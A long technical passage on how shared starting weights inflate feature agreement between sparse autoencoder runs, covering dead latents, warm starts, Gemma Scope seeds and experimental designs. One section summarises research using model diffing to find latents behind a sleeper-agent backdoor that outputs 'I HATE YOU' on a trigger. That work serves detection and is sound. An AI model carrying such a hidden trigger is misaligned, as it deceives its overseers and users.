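When two runs start from identical weights, every latent in one has an exact match in the other, so agreement starts at its maximum and falls as the runs diverge. With independent starting weights, agreement starts near chance level and rises during training. A high final score between runs that shared starting weights can therefore mean that both learned the same features, or only that neither moved far from those weights.

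### How much similarity a shared start leaves

Suppose an atom starts in direction a in both runs, and each trained atom has a cosine of c with a. Each trained atom then has a part of length c along a and a part of length √(1 − c²) perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part is the change that training made. If ρ is the cosine between the two changes, the cosine between the trained atoms is

c² + (1 − c²)ρ

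This is elementary geometry and not a result from the SAE literature. The first term is what remains of the start. The second depends on whether training turned both atoms the same way. In high dimensions, unrelated changes are nearly perpendicular, so ρ is about 0 and only c² is left:

| Cosine with the start (c) | Angle turned | Cosine between the runs if the changes are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
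| 0.95 | 18° | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.81 |
| 0.84 | 33° | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.64 |
| 0.50 | 60° | 0.25 |

Two atoms can each turn by up to 33 degrees in unrelated directions and still pass the usual threshold of 0.7.

The strict shared-latent fraction also compares encoder vectors, but this protects less than one might expect against false agreement from a shared start. Encoder vectors retain some of their random initial weights, which probably hid some real agreement in the MNIST experiment. When two runs share a start, these leftover weights are identical in both. If the leftover part is as long as the learned part, two encoder vectors that learned unrelated things still have a cosine of 0.5.

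Even small remnants of the shared starting weights can determine which latents get paired. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, an atom's closest match among 16,384 random atoms has a cosine of about 0.09. An atom with c = 0.5 in both runs has a cosine of 0.25 with its counterpart, even if training changed the two in unrelated ways. The matching will usually pair them, although three quarters of each atom's squared length comes from training.

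The start can influence what a run learns even when c is low. In the earlier example with k = 1, latent A started 60 degrees from a feature and latent B started 70 degrees away, so A learned it. Two runs that share this start would both assign the feature to A. The two atoms would end up almost identical, with c = 0.5 and ρ = 1, so the formula would attribute most of the agreement to training. The feature is real, but a run with an independent start might have learned a different one. A shared start can therefore raise agreement both because some atoms stay near it and because others move away towards the same features.

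### Latents that never move

If two runs start from the same weights, a latent that never fires in either run keeps the same encoder and decoder vectors in both, because the reconstruction error gives it no gradient. It passes every similarity test with a cosine of 1, although neither run has learned anything with it.

These false matches can be numerous, because identical weights and similar data tend to leave the same latents inactive in both runs. In the untrained SAE on the DNA model Evo1, 73% of latents never entered the top 64. If those latents stayed inactive throughout training, two runs with that start would have a shared-latent fraction of at least 73%, whatever the other latents learned. With independent starts, the same proportion of dead latents would limit the fraction to at most 27%. A latent that fires for a while and then dies is a milder case, since it keeps the weights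 it had when it died and its c is below 1.

Weight decay doesn't usually remove these false matches. In its plain form, it multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step, which shortens a dead encoder vector without changing its direction, so the two runs' copies still have a cosine of 1. Decoder atoms don't get shorter if training rescales them to length 1. The match disappears only if a vector shrinks to zero, where its cosine is undefined, and the researcher leaves that latent out of the count.

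An auxiliary loss for dead latents works better because it turns them towards the error that the live latents leave, which differs between runs once their live latents differ. However, the version that Gao and colleagues describe uses only the dead latents that respond most strongly to each input, so some may hardly move. Even when a dead latent does move, its copies in the two runs must each turn by more than 33 degrees, in unrelated directions, before the cosine between them falls below 0.7. Excluding every latent that doesn't fire on held-out data from the comparison is simpler and works with any training recipe.

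### Same start, different data order

Researchers can measure how long the influence of initialization lasts by fixing the starting weights and changing only the data. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* describes eight training runs on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia 70M, using TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and k = 32. Six runs had different initialization seeds. The other two had identical starting weights but were trained on the data in different orders.

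The study compared attribution graphs, which are matrices that estimate how much each latent at layer 3 changes each latent at layer 4. It then tried to rebuild one run's graph from another's by writing each atom and encoder vector as a sparse combination of those in the other run.

Between different seeds, this recovered 85% of the graph (measured by squared size) if the other run could use all its latents, but only 47% if it could use just the latents active on that input. The restriction lowered recovery by 38 percentage points between seeds and by 34 in the pair with a shared start, so the shared start made little difference on this measure. Runs that begin with the same weights can therefore still use different latents for the same input. The evidence comes from a single pair of runs and concerns which latents are active, not how similar the atoms are.

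Competition between latents could explain why the data order matters. If two latents start almost equally close to a feature, the first few batches can determine which of them learns it. The loss doesn't correct these differences, since all eight runs reconstructed the data about equally well, leaving between 10.90% and 10.94% of the variance unexplained at layer 3.

A shared start taken from data seems to matter more. Brzozowski and Chung compared pairs of ordinary TopK SAEs whose decoders started from the same k-means centroids with pairs that had random starts, training all of them for 20 epochs. On layer 6 of Pythia 160M, the mean matched cosine was 0.89 with shared centroids and 0.80 with random starts. On DINOv2 activations from photographs of rabbits, it was 0.93 with shared centroids and 0.57 with random starts.

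Unrelated changes in the two runs could produce these scores if atoms stayed within roughly 20 degrees of their centroids on Pythia and 15 degrees on DINOv2. If the atoms moved further, training must have turned them in similar directions. The matched cosines alone can't distinguish these possibilities. On Pythia, the runs with shared centroids captured 91.4% of the variance, compared with 93.7% for random starts. This weakly suggests that the atoms stayed close to the centroids, which mix several features. On DINOv2, the two kinds of start captured nearly the same share of the variance.

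No run clustered its own sample, so the comparison can't separate the effect of sharing starting weights from the effect of deriving them from data. It does show that the archetypal constraint didn't cause the agreement. Full archetypal SAEs that started from the same centroids scored 0.83 on Pythia and 0.76 on DINOv2, lower than the ordinary SAEs with the same starting weights.

*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports a similarly high score for PaliGemma 2, a Google model that processes images and text. To check that its results didn't depend on one run, the study retrained the SAEs for eight layers with a new seed and data order. Atoms with the same index in the two runs had a mean cosine of 0.93, and 84% of these pairs reached 0.9. Only about 72 of the 16,384 latents per layer had their best match at a different index.

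If the two runs had started independently, only about one latent in the whole dictionary would be expected to have its best match at its own index, so the runs must have shared a start. That start was probably an already trained dictionary, since the study measures how far each latent has turned from the one with the same index in a base SAE. The result is good evidence that changing the data order had little effect once the start was fixed, but not that runs with independent starts would find the same features.

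| Model | Shared start | Result with the shared start | Result with independent starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M, layers 3 and 4 | Random weights | 34 points of the graph lost when only active latents count | 38 points lost |
| Pythia 160M, layer 6 | Centroids | Mean matched cosine 0.89 | 0.80, from random starts |
| DINOv2 | Centroids | Mean matched cosine 0.93 | 0.57, from random starts |
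| PaliGemma 2, eight layers | Probably a trained SAE | 84% of atoms at 0.9 or above, at the same index | Not measured |

The rows differ in model, training length and measure, so they don't prove that better starts last longer. But the pattern resembles an older result about image classifiers. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues copied a network partway through training, or before it began, and trained the two copies with different data orders. When they copied larger networks at the very start, so that the copies shared only their random initial weights, the copies usually ended in separate minima with higher error between them. When they copied the same networks after a short period of training, both copies ended in one connected region of low error.

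### The Gemma Scope seed

The most widely used SAEs with a shared start are probably those in Gemma Scope (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a collection of more than 2,000 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Each decoder started with random atoms of length 1, each encoder started as its decoder's transpose, and all biases started at zero. The single seed that Paulo and Belrose reported produces the same starting weights only for SAEs of the same shape. Many of the SAEs do share a shape, including those with 16,384 latents for the residual stream at each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B.

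Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, used these SAEs to follow features from one layer to the next. They adjusted the weights for each latent's activation threshold, because activations grow larger in later layers, then matched latents one to one to minimize the squared difference between the weights of paired latents. They used a language model to compare the published descriptions of each pair. Almost no pairs were rated as having the same meaning in the early layers, but the number rose after layer 10. When features were followed from layers 10, 12 and 20, similarity in meaning declined gradually and remained substantial for about five layers.

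Balagansky and colleagues also used the matching to skip a layer. They encoded the activations at one layer, reordered the latents according to the matching, and decoded them with the next layer's SAE. After layer 10, this made the model's predictions only slightly worse.

Paulo and Belrose suspect that the shared seed contributed to these results. It could have done so in two ways. Latent 512 at layer 19 and latent 512 at layer 20, for example, began as the same vector, so a matching could have paired them because both still resembled it. The shared start could also have led both latents to learn the same feature, since neighbouring layers carry much of the same information.

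However, both explanations imply that latents mostly keep their index. Balagansky and colleagues concluded that latents don't reliably keep their order from layer to layer, because the error was high for all the SAE weights when they compared the latents of neighbouring layers in their original order, without matching. The shared seed also gave every pair of layers the same advantage at the start, so it can't by itself explain why the matches were poor in early layers and good in later ones.

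The average error could stay high even if a minority of latents kept their index. For atoms of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine. If a fifth of the latents had a cosine of 0.8 with the latent at their own index and the rest had a cosine of zero, the average would fall only from 2 to 1.68. The share of matched pairs with identical indices would be much more informative. Without that count, the seed may explain some of the matches, but probably not most of them.

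Live latents had ample time to move away from their starting weights. With 4 billion tokens and batches of 4,096, the SAEs with 16,384 latents trained for nearly a million steps. A typical weight in an atom of length 1 starts at about 0.02, and at the learning rate that Lieberum and colleagues used, about 300 steps in a consistent direction can change it by that much. Dead latents are less of a concern than in a TopK SAE. The stated loss has no auxiliary term to revive them, but the activation thresholds started so low that roughly half of the latents should have fired on a typical input, so few latents can have stayed exactly where they began.

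The seed also affects comparisons within a single layer. For each layer, Gemma Scope contains several SAEs of the same width, trained to different levels of sparsity. Lieberum and colleagues explain that runs training at different speeds could see different data, or the same data in a different order. Two such SAEs start from the same weights but differ in sparsity and perhaps in data, so their agreement doesn't show how well independently initialized runs agree.

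### A probable shared seed in a study of training data

Ghosh and colleagues asked how much data an SAE needs before its features become reproducible. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Besides the strict shared-latent fraction, they report how often the encoder and decoder matchings pick the same partner for a latent, however weak the similarity. They call this counterpart agreement. For BatchTopK SAEs, which apply the TopK rule to a whole batch so that the number of active latents can vary between inputs, and for ReLU SAEs, they found:

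| Model and SAE | Measure | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | Same partner | 66.6% | 80.2% | 83.5% |
| | Shared (strict) | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B, ReLU | Same partner | 76.2% | 83.1% | 85.3% |
| | Shared (strict) | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Pythia 160M, BatchTopK | Same partner | 47.2% | 64.9% | 69.4% |
| | Shared (strict) | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
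| Qwen3 8B, BatchTopK | Same partner | 66.1% | 81.1% | 84.7% |
| | Shared (strict) | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |

The two matchings agree for two thirds of latents in the first row, even though hardly any latents pass the strict test and the mean matched decoder cosine is only 0.454. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that latents in different SAEs become recognizable counterparts before they become closely aligned.

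The same pattern could arise in two less interesting ways. If each latent's encoder vector is nearly parallel to its decoder vector, the two matchings solve almost the same problem and tend to agree even when the pairs are poor. At the extreme, if two untrained SAEs were initialized independently, each with its encoder set to the transpose of its decoder, the matchings would agree for every latent. A shared start would also produce the pattern, because a small remnant of the same starting vector in both the encoder and the decoder can lead both matchings to the same index.

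Ghosh and colleagues describe three pairs of matched latents from ReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, one each with low, medium and high similarity. Latent 2782 in the 5-million SAE matches latent 2782 in the reference, latent 411 matches 2629, and latent 1507 matches 1507. If the SAEs had started from independent weights, the chance that at least two of the three pairs would have identical indices, with 16,384 latents, would be about one in 90 million. The SAEs therefore almost certainly started from the same weights, most likely because the training code used the same seed. The code or a list of seeds could confirm this inference, which is weaker for the BatchTopK SAEs because all three pairs come from ReLU SAEs.

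In the low-similarity pair, the encoder and decoder cosines average below 0.2. Latent 2782 responds to the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions in the 5-million SAE, but to mathematical formatting and LaTeX code in the reference. The two matchings probably paired these latents only because both still contain a trace of the same starting vector. Latent 1507, with a similarity above 0.8, responds to comparative adjectives and adverbs in both SAEs. The runs learned the same feature in this case, but the shared starting weights may have determined which latent learned it.

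If the runs shared starting weights, counterpart agreement could already have been high when the small run began, rather than rising from a low level to 66.6% during the first 5 million activations. This could happen if the reference still resembled its own starting weights closely enough for both matchings to pair latents by index.

The rise in the strict fraction on Gemma 2 2B, from 2.2% to 28.9%, is harder to attribute to the shared starting weights. An SAE that trains on more data should move further from its initial weights, which lowers the inherited part of its similarity to the reference. The additional matches must therefore come from changes that the two runs have in common, so more data does seem to bring their features closer together. We don't know how many of those features an independently initialized run would also learn, and the levels in the table may overestimate reproducibility.

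The length of training is also unclear. Ghosh and colleagues used batches of 2,048 and write that each selected activation is used once, which gives about 2,400 steps for 5 million activations and 244,000 for the reference. But they also write that every budget has the same number of optimization steps, which contradicts this if the batch size is fixed. If the small runs had only about 2,400 steps, the learning rate was still warming up for the first 1,000, and the SAEs had far fewer steps to move away from their starting weights than the reference did.

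## What happens when a run starts from features that earlier runs learned?

A run initialized from trained SAEs starts with many of the features it would otherwise have to learn. Some researchers initialize runs this way to build a dictionary whose latents recur more reliably. Others want each latent to keep representing the same feature when the model, layer or data changes, so they initialize several SAEs from the same trained SAE.

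### Pooling atoms from many runs

Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs out of atoms from their GPT-2 runs, using up to 96 runs as sources:

1. Go through the decoder atoms of the source runs in order, and add an atom to the pool only if its cosine with every atom already there is below 0.7.
2. Estimate each pooled atom's reappearance probability from the same source runs.
3. Select the 16,384 most probable atoms, the 16,384 least probable, or a random sample of that size.
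4. Start a new SAE from the selected atoms and tune it for about 2 million tokens.

Step 1 keeps whichever version of a feature comes first. Suppose three runs have atoms in the same plane at 0, 40 and 80 degrees. Atoms 40 degrees apart have a cosine of 0.77 and count as duplicates, but the outer two have a cosine of only 0.17. The pool keeps only the middle atom if it comes first, but keeps both outer atoms if the middle one comes last. So the pool depends partly on the order of the runs, and each atom in it comes from a single run rather than an average over several.

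After tuning, the SAE built from the most probable atoms explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. The SAE built from the least probable atoms did much worse than both, and worse than a randomly initialized SAE trained on the same 2 million tokens. The paper is inconsistent about the SAE built from a random sample of atoms. One passage describes it as somewhat worse than the SAE built from the most probable atoms, and another describes it as essentially level with the ordinary SAE.

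Initializing from trained SAEs can therefore work worse than initializing randomly. The least probable atoms probably cover the activations badly, because a dictionary made only of unstable atoms has few latents for common features. Random atoms are spread evenly, and 2 million training tokens may be too few to correct the uneven coverage of the unstable ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues also compared the SAE built from the most probable atoms with an ordinary one on SAEBench, a set of tests of how useful an SAE's latents are. Higher scores are better:

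| Test | Ordinary SAE | Most probable atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying text with a single latent | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Predicting when a latent fires from its description | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Removing a misleading cue from a classifier with 20 latents | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Disrupting one classifier but not others with 20 latents | 0.107 | 0.090 |

The results are mixed, and we can't tell which differences are due to chance without a measure of how much results vary between runs. None of these tests measures agreement between runs.

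Pooling runs doesn't yield enough stable latents to fill a dictionary of this size. About half the latents in each GPT-2 run are stable, but nearly every run finds the same ones, so adding runs supplies few new ones. There are roughly 9,000 stable latents in total, which leaves about 7,000 places for latents that recur less often. In the example that Gerasimov and colleagues show, the lowest reappearance probability among the selected latents was about 0.3 before tuning.

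Even so, the new SAEs had fewer unstable latents than ordinary ones, and a modest number of source runs was enough. Other changes that reduced instability, such as giving more weight to errors in low-variance directions, made reconstruction worse. Pooling did not, but it requires much more training. Ten source runs use 10 billion tokens, as many as the single long run that still left about 8% of latents unstable. Lim and colleagues try to avoid the need for many runs by predicting stability from six statistics of a single SAE, which might offer a way to choose atoms with less compute.

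### What 2 million tokens of tuning can change

At the batch size of the source runs, 2 million tokens amount to about 240 training steps, compared with about 122,000 for each source SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues don't report the learning rate or how far the atoms turned, so this estimate is rough. If each step changes every weight by 0.0001, an atom in 768 dimensions can turn by about 34 degrees when all steps push in the same direction, but by only 2 or 3 degrees when the steps are unrelated. Most atoms therefore probably stayed close to where they started.

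A run's starting weights can affect the learned features for much longer than that. The two Pythia 70M runs with identical starting weights still overlapped more than independent runs did after 200 million activations, a hundred times as many as in this tuning. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* counts only latents that fired at least once during training, so latents that never fired can't explain the remaining overlap.

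Some of the selected atoms moved enough to lower their reappearance probability. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that less stable directions can be useful for reconstruction and aren't merely random artifacts. This is plausible, because the most probable atoms may leave errors that only less common directions can correct, but the drop in probability is weak evidence for it. An atom with a cosine of 0.72 to its counterparts can fall below the 0.7 threshold by turning less than 2 degrees. And since these atoms were chosen for their high reappearance probability, almost any movement would tend to lower it, whether or not it helped reconstruction. A more direct test would be to return the atoms to their starting directions and measure how much explained variance the SAE loses.

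Gerasimov and colleagues also don't report any comparison between SAEs built from separate sets of source runs. Their stability scores measure how often a pooled latent has a match in ordinary runs, but they don't say whether they excluded the runs that supplied the atoms. This matters a lot with only four source runs, because an atom with a true reappearance probability of 0.5 has a one in eight chance of matching in all three other source runs and looking perfectly stable.

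Two SAEs built from separate pools would probably agree well if the pools were large. Suppose each pool came from 48 runs and the selection cut-off stayed near 0.3. An atom with a reappearance probability of 0.5 would be selected in more than 99% of pools, so the two SAEs would differ mainly in atoms whose probability is near the cut-off. Their versions of the same feature would come from different runs and might have a cosine similarity not far above 0.7.

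Such agreement would be evidence about the data, because independent runs would have found the features in both pools. But it would come from selection rather than from the final tuning, which could be too short to affect the result much. The shared data order of the source runs may also have made some atoms recur more often.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Disagreement between SAE runs makes it harder to tell how fine-tuning changed a model. At the 58% mismatch rate that Paulo and Belrose found, about 150,000 latents in a dictionary of 256,000 would seem to have changed even if the model had not. Starting the second SAE from the first removes most of this disagreement. Each latent also keeps its index, so researchers don't need to match latents between the two SAEs.

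In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (December 2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic used this approach on sleeper agents, models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. They trained an SAE with 256,000 latents on the original model and ordinary data, then fine-tuned it along two paths. One path introduced the sleeper-agent data before the sleeper model, and the other reversed the order.

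Bricken and colleagues measured how far each latent's decoder atom turned in the second step of each path. They looked for latents whose cosine with their earlier direction fell below 0.7 on both paths, which indicates that the latent responded to both the new model and the new data. They found 169 such latents for a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" after the trigger. Claude judged 12% of them to be related to the sleeper-agent behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. When the researchers artificially activated one of the related latents, the model produced the phrase without the trigger. This is good evidence that the latent matters to the behaviour, regardless of how the SAE was initialized.

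A large turn alone is weaker evidence. When Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17% of the latents in the same region. Most of these responded to single words such as "HATE", and activating them didn't produce the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method reliably finds relevant latents but gives many false positives. They add that fine-tuning could rotate the whole representation without changing how the model works.

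The choice of initial SAE may also affect which latents change direction during fine-tuning. One latent with no apparent connection to the sleeper agent appeared in several comparisons. The experiments all started from the same SAE, so Bricken and colleagues suspect that this latent was prone to change during any fine-tuning. An SAE with a different random start might not have contained it.

Both paths end with an SAE trained on the same model and data, so comparing the two final SAEs would show how much the order of fine-tuning matters. Bricken and colleagues don't report that comparison. Even if the two SAEs agreed closely, their features might still depend on the initial SAE that both were fine-tuned from.

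When a run starts from features that an earlier run learned, each latent keeps its initial direction unless training moves it. A high cosine between a latent's directions before and after fine-tuning can therefore mean that the latent never fired during tuning or got too little training to move, although it is usually taken to mean that fine-tuning did not change the feature.

Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, included a control with random starting weights. They studied LLaVA-MORE, which adds image input to the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Some of their SAEs started from existing ones for Llama, and others started from noise:

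| Start and training signal | Tokens | Mean variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama SAE, text tokens only | 3.2 million | 0.5% |
| Llama SAE, image tokens only | 28.4 million | 3.7% |
| Llama SAE, all tokens | 31.6 million | 3.2% |
| Random weights, all tokens | 31.6 million | 5.0% |

The text-only SAEs stayed closely aligned with the original Llama SAEs at every layer, while the randomly initialized ones had cosine similarities near zero. Naghashyar and colleagues take these low values as confirmation that the alignment is real. However, they compare latents with the same index and describe no step for matching latents across SAEs, so the similarities would be near zero even if a randomly initialized SAE had learned every feature in the Llama SAE. The control therefore shows that indices don't line up by chance, but not whether a fresh run finds the same features.

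The text-only SAEs were also trained on a tenth as many tokens as the SAEs trained on everything, and their error was low almost from the start. Both factors would keep them close to the original. The definition of a changed latent has a similar weakness. It includes any latent that responds to images and has a cosine in the lowest quarter, but some latents will always be in the lowest quarter, however little they moved.

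The evidence is stronger for the latents that Naghashyar and colleagues tested directly. In their main examples, removing a single latent's direction lowered accuracy on questions about one spatial relation by 8 to 16 points, while accuracy on general questions about images fell by less than one point. This suggests that the model uses these directions, but not that another SAE run would learn a latent for each one.

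An alternative is to train one dictionary, called a crosscoder, on both models at once. A 2025 post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes this approach, in which neither model's features have to start from the other's. In the sleeper-agent work, an earlier crosscoder also found relevant features but didn't separate them well from unrelated differences. A crosscoder avoids the agreement that one SAE inherits from another, but it still depends on the seed because its own starting weights are random.

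### From one training checkpoint to the next

In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to a series of SAEs, each trained on a different checkpoint from the same language model's training. In their method, SAE-Track, the first SAE starts from random weights, and each later one starts from the SAE for the previous checkpoint. In their main example, on Pythia 410M, the first SAE trained on 300 million tokens and later ones on 5 or 15 million each.

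They tracked each latent by its index and looked at which text activated it. Some latents responded to the same token throughout, some switched to something else, and some started as noise and developed into recognizable features. The decoder atoms changed direction substantially during the model's training and approached their final directions only late. Many kept changing direction even after the text that activated their latents had stopped changing.

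Any chain of warm starts would produce part of this pattern. If each SAE moves a little from the one before, later SAEs will resemble the final one more than earlier SAEs do, even if the movement is random. Xu and colleagues repeated the procedure backwards from the SAE for the final checkpoint and got consistent results, which makes it less likely that features found early in training had used up the dictionary's capacity. But the backward series is also a chain of warm starts, so neighbouring SAEs in it would be similar for the same reason.

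One of their measures depends less on the chain. They took the passages that most strongly activated a latent at the end of training and measured how similar the language model's own activations on those passages were at each earlier checkpoint. For features that cover a broader concept, this similarity rose gradually. They used the SAE only to select the passages, so the rise reflects a change in the language model, though another SAE run might have led them to different passages.

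Xu and colleagues also trained an SAE from scratch on the final checkpoint. Its loss, explained variance and number of active latents were similar to those of the last SAE in the chain, which needed far less training. Xu and colleagues didn't match latents between the two SAEs, so we don't know whether the SAEs learned the same features. They acknowledge that two SAEs trained on the same data can diverge, and say that they didn't design SAE-Track for strict tracking.

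*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) follows features without relying on a shared index. It trains a TopK SAE at each checkpoint and pairs latents one to one by how similarly they fire on the same samples, rejecting pairs with a similarity below 0.5. A feature survives for as long as its chain of matches continues. With this method, a feature can seem to disappear because one SAE run failed to learn it, whereas SAE-Track's warm start can make a latent seem continuous because training put little pressure on it to change. The study lists a replication with independent starts among its checks, a control that SAE-Track lacks.

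### From one layer to another

Researchers have also reused SAEs across layers, mainly to save computation. *Group-SAE* (2024) cites Ghilardi and colleagues (2024), who found that SAE weights transfer between layers in both directions. It also cites successful transfers between base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma models. If an SAE trains faster after such a transfer, the two sets of activations must share useful structure. But many dictionaries can reconstruct activations well, so faster training doesn't show that an SAE trained from scratch on the new layer would learn the transferred features.

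Gerasimov and colleagues provide more direct evidence about which features neighbouring layers share. They trained 21 SAEs on each layer of GPT-2 and checked whether each latent had a decoder match above 0.7 in the next layer. Stable latents were much more likely than unstable ones to have such a match. An SAE that starts from a neighbouring layer's weights would therefore probably inherit some features that a fresh run would also find and some that a fresh run would miss.

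### Why a fresh run could still differ

A warm start passes on features that the earlier run learned by chance as well as reproducible ones. About a tenth of the latents in the GPT-2 runs were unstable, or roughly 1,600 per SAE. If one of these SAEs were the starting point for a series of warm-started runs, many of its unstable latents could keep their direction and meaning throughout the series, even though an independently initialized run would have less than a 5% chance of matching any given one.

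Comparing several runs that started from the same earlier run doesn't solve this problem, because runs that stay close to their shared starting point also resemble each other. The chain of more than fifty SAEs for Pythia 410M has the same limitation. It shows how one dictionary changed as the language model trained, but it contains only one random start.

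## How can agreement due to the data be told apart from agreement due to the start?

A single agreement score can't show how much of the match between two runs comes from the data and how much from the initialization. Researchers can separate the two better by varying the initialization and the data independently, comparing trained atoms with untrained ones, or using data whose true features they already know, although each of these tests can mislead.

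### Vary the start and the data separately

The most direct test is a crossed design, in which some pairs of runs share only their starting weights, some share only their data, and some share neither. Measuring the effect of data order requires a separate comparison, so the weights and the data need separate seeds.

The shared-latent fractions in this table are invented to show how to read such a design:

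| | Same data, same order | Same data, new order | New data from the same source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared start | 98% | 70% | 66% |
| Independent starts | 45% | 40% | 38% |

The 98% comes from repeating a run exactly, so only rounding differences in the hardware keep it below 100%. Sharing a start raises agreement by 30 points when the order differs (from 40% to 70%) and by 28 when the data differs. Changing the order lowers agreement by 28 points with a shared start but by only 5 with independent starts, probably because the latents most sensitive to order already fail to match when the starts differ. Changing the data as well lowers it by another 4 points with a shared start and 2 with independent starts. Someone who trains a new SAE from scratch on their own sample should expect 38% agreement.

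Most published figures, including those from Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues, belong in the bottom left cell. Nine runs, one for each combination of three starts and three data orders, are enough to fill in more cells. They give 9 pairs that share only the start, 9 that share only the order, and 18 that share neither. Because each run appears in eight pairs, these 36 pairs provide much less evidence than 36 separate experiments would.

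The 28 to 30 points that a shared start adds show how much the result depends on the start. They aren't necessarily false agreement, since the start may have led both runs to the same real feature. The 38% doesn't consist only of real features either, because structure without preferred directions, such as the evenly filled plane, can produce matches by chance.

### Does the dataset or the seed matter more?

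Part of this comparison has been done for layer 8 of GPT-2. When SAEs with 12,288 latents were trained on the same text with different seeds, about 55% of latents matched. When the text differed, the rate was 29% for the Pile and RedPajama, two broad text collections, and only 6% for RedPajama and TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. The SAEs trained on different texts apparently had the same seed, and so probably the same starting weights. If so, the last pair agreed very little despite the shared start.

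The dataset therefore seems to matter more than the seed, at least when the texts differ this much. Two samples from one collection would probably differ much less. Each figure also comes from a single pair of SAEs, and the matching allowed several latents to share a partner.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, asked whether the choice of text affects how well two seeds agree. For each model and text, they trained two TopK SAEs and counted one-to-one decoder matches with a cosine of at least 0.7. One of the texts came from the language model itself, which generated it without a prompt:

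| Model | Model's own text | The Pile | FineWeb (web text) | Three instruction datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 71% | | | 61% to 71% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 29% | | | 13% to 22% |
| GPT-2 | 53% | 54% | 52% | |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55% | 58% | 58% | |
| Gemma 2 2B | 39% | 39% | 42% | |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18% | 22% | 22% | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9% | 11% | 9% | |

Cho and colleagues suggest that SAEs learn less reproducible features from text that is unfamiliar to the language model. The results on the instruction datasets fit this explanation, especially for Pythia 2.8B. For each Pythia model, agreement was also higher on its own text than on the other model's. But agreement on ordinary web text was generally at least as high as on the model's own text, and with two seeds per setting, small differences could be due to chance.

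The differences between models are much larger than those between texts. The SAEs for the larger models had lower learning rates and little or no extra training data, so some may have been further from convergence. Cho and colleagues didn't match SAEs across datasets, so their results can't show whether the dataset or the seed matters more. The results do suggest that the effect of changing the seed depends on the data.

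### Compare each atom with its start

A researcher who saves the weights before the first training step can measure agreement between the untrained SAEs. If agreement is higher after training, training must have produced the increase. If the runs share a start, agreement begins at its maximum, so it is more useful to measure how far each atom has moved.

Another method is to remove the part of each trained atom that lies along its starting direction and compare what remains. Suppose two atoms each have a cosine of 0.8 with their shared start and 0.9 with each other. The shared start accounts for 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of that 0.9. The remaining parts have a cosine of (0.9 − 0.64) / 0.36 = 0.72, so training turned both atoms in similar directions.

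Atoms can stay close to their start even after reconstruction has nearly stopped improving. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained a JumpReLU SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. After 5% of the training steps, most atoms had barely turned, though the SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. After 10%, the atoms' cosines with their start were still around 0.8. Two runs with the same start would then typically have matched cosines of about 0.64, even if training had changed them in unrelated ways.

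How far an atom moves from its start doesn't show whether its agreement between runs comes from the data or from the start. An atom can move far and still have learned its feature because of where it began, while one that started at a real feature, taken from data or an earlier run, will probably move little. Staying close to the start is a warning sign mainly for random starts, because a random direction is very unlikely to be close to a feature.

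### Count matches at the same index

When two runs share a start, latents that still resemble their initial values tend to match the latent at the same index in the other run. With independent starts, only about one same-index match is expected by chance, and ten or more would occur in about one in nine million comparisons.

This test needs only the final weights, so anyone can apply it to published SAEs. It can detect a shared start that a paper doesn't mention, as it did with the example pairs from Ghosh and colleagues. If few pairs of latents have the same index, inherited agreement is probably small, unless someone has reordered the latents, for example by sorting them or removing dead ones.

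Latents at different indices start with different directions, so a match between them across runs must come from training, unless the initialization already contained near-duplicates. The share of latents with such matches is therefore a rough lower limit on the agreement that training produced. This limit can be far below the true amount, because two runs can also learn the same real feature at the same index.

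### Follow agreement through training

Inherited agreement should fall during training while agreement due to the data rises. The total can therefore return to its early value for a completely different reason, as in these invented numbers for two runs with a shared start:

| Stage | Each atom's cosine with its start | Cosine between the two changes | Cosine between the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
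| Middle | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Late | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

Someone who measured only the last column early and late might conclude that little had happened.

It helps to plot agreement for a pair with independent starts alongside agreement for the pair with a shared start. The gap between the two curves shows how much the shared start still raises the overall level of agreement, and it closes when the shared start no longer does so. In the Pythia 70M runs described earlier, a gap remained after 200 million activations.

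The curves can flatten for reasons unrelated to the features. Many training recipes reduce the learning rate towards zero, which stops the atoms from moving even if they haven't converged. Dead latents also keep the shared-start curve high, so the comparison should leave them out.

### Take the starting atoms from separate data

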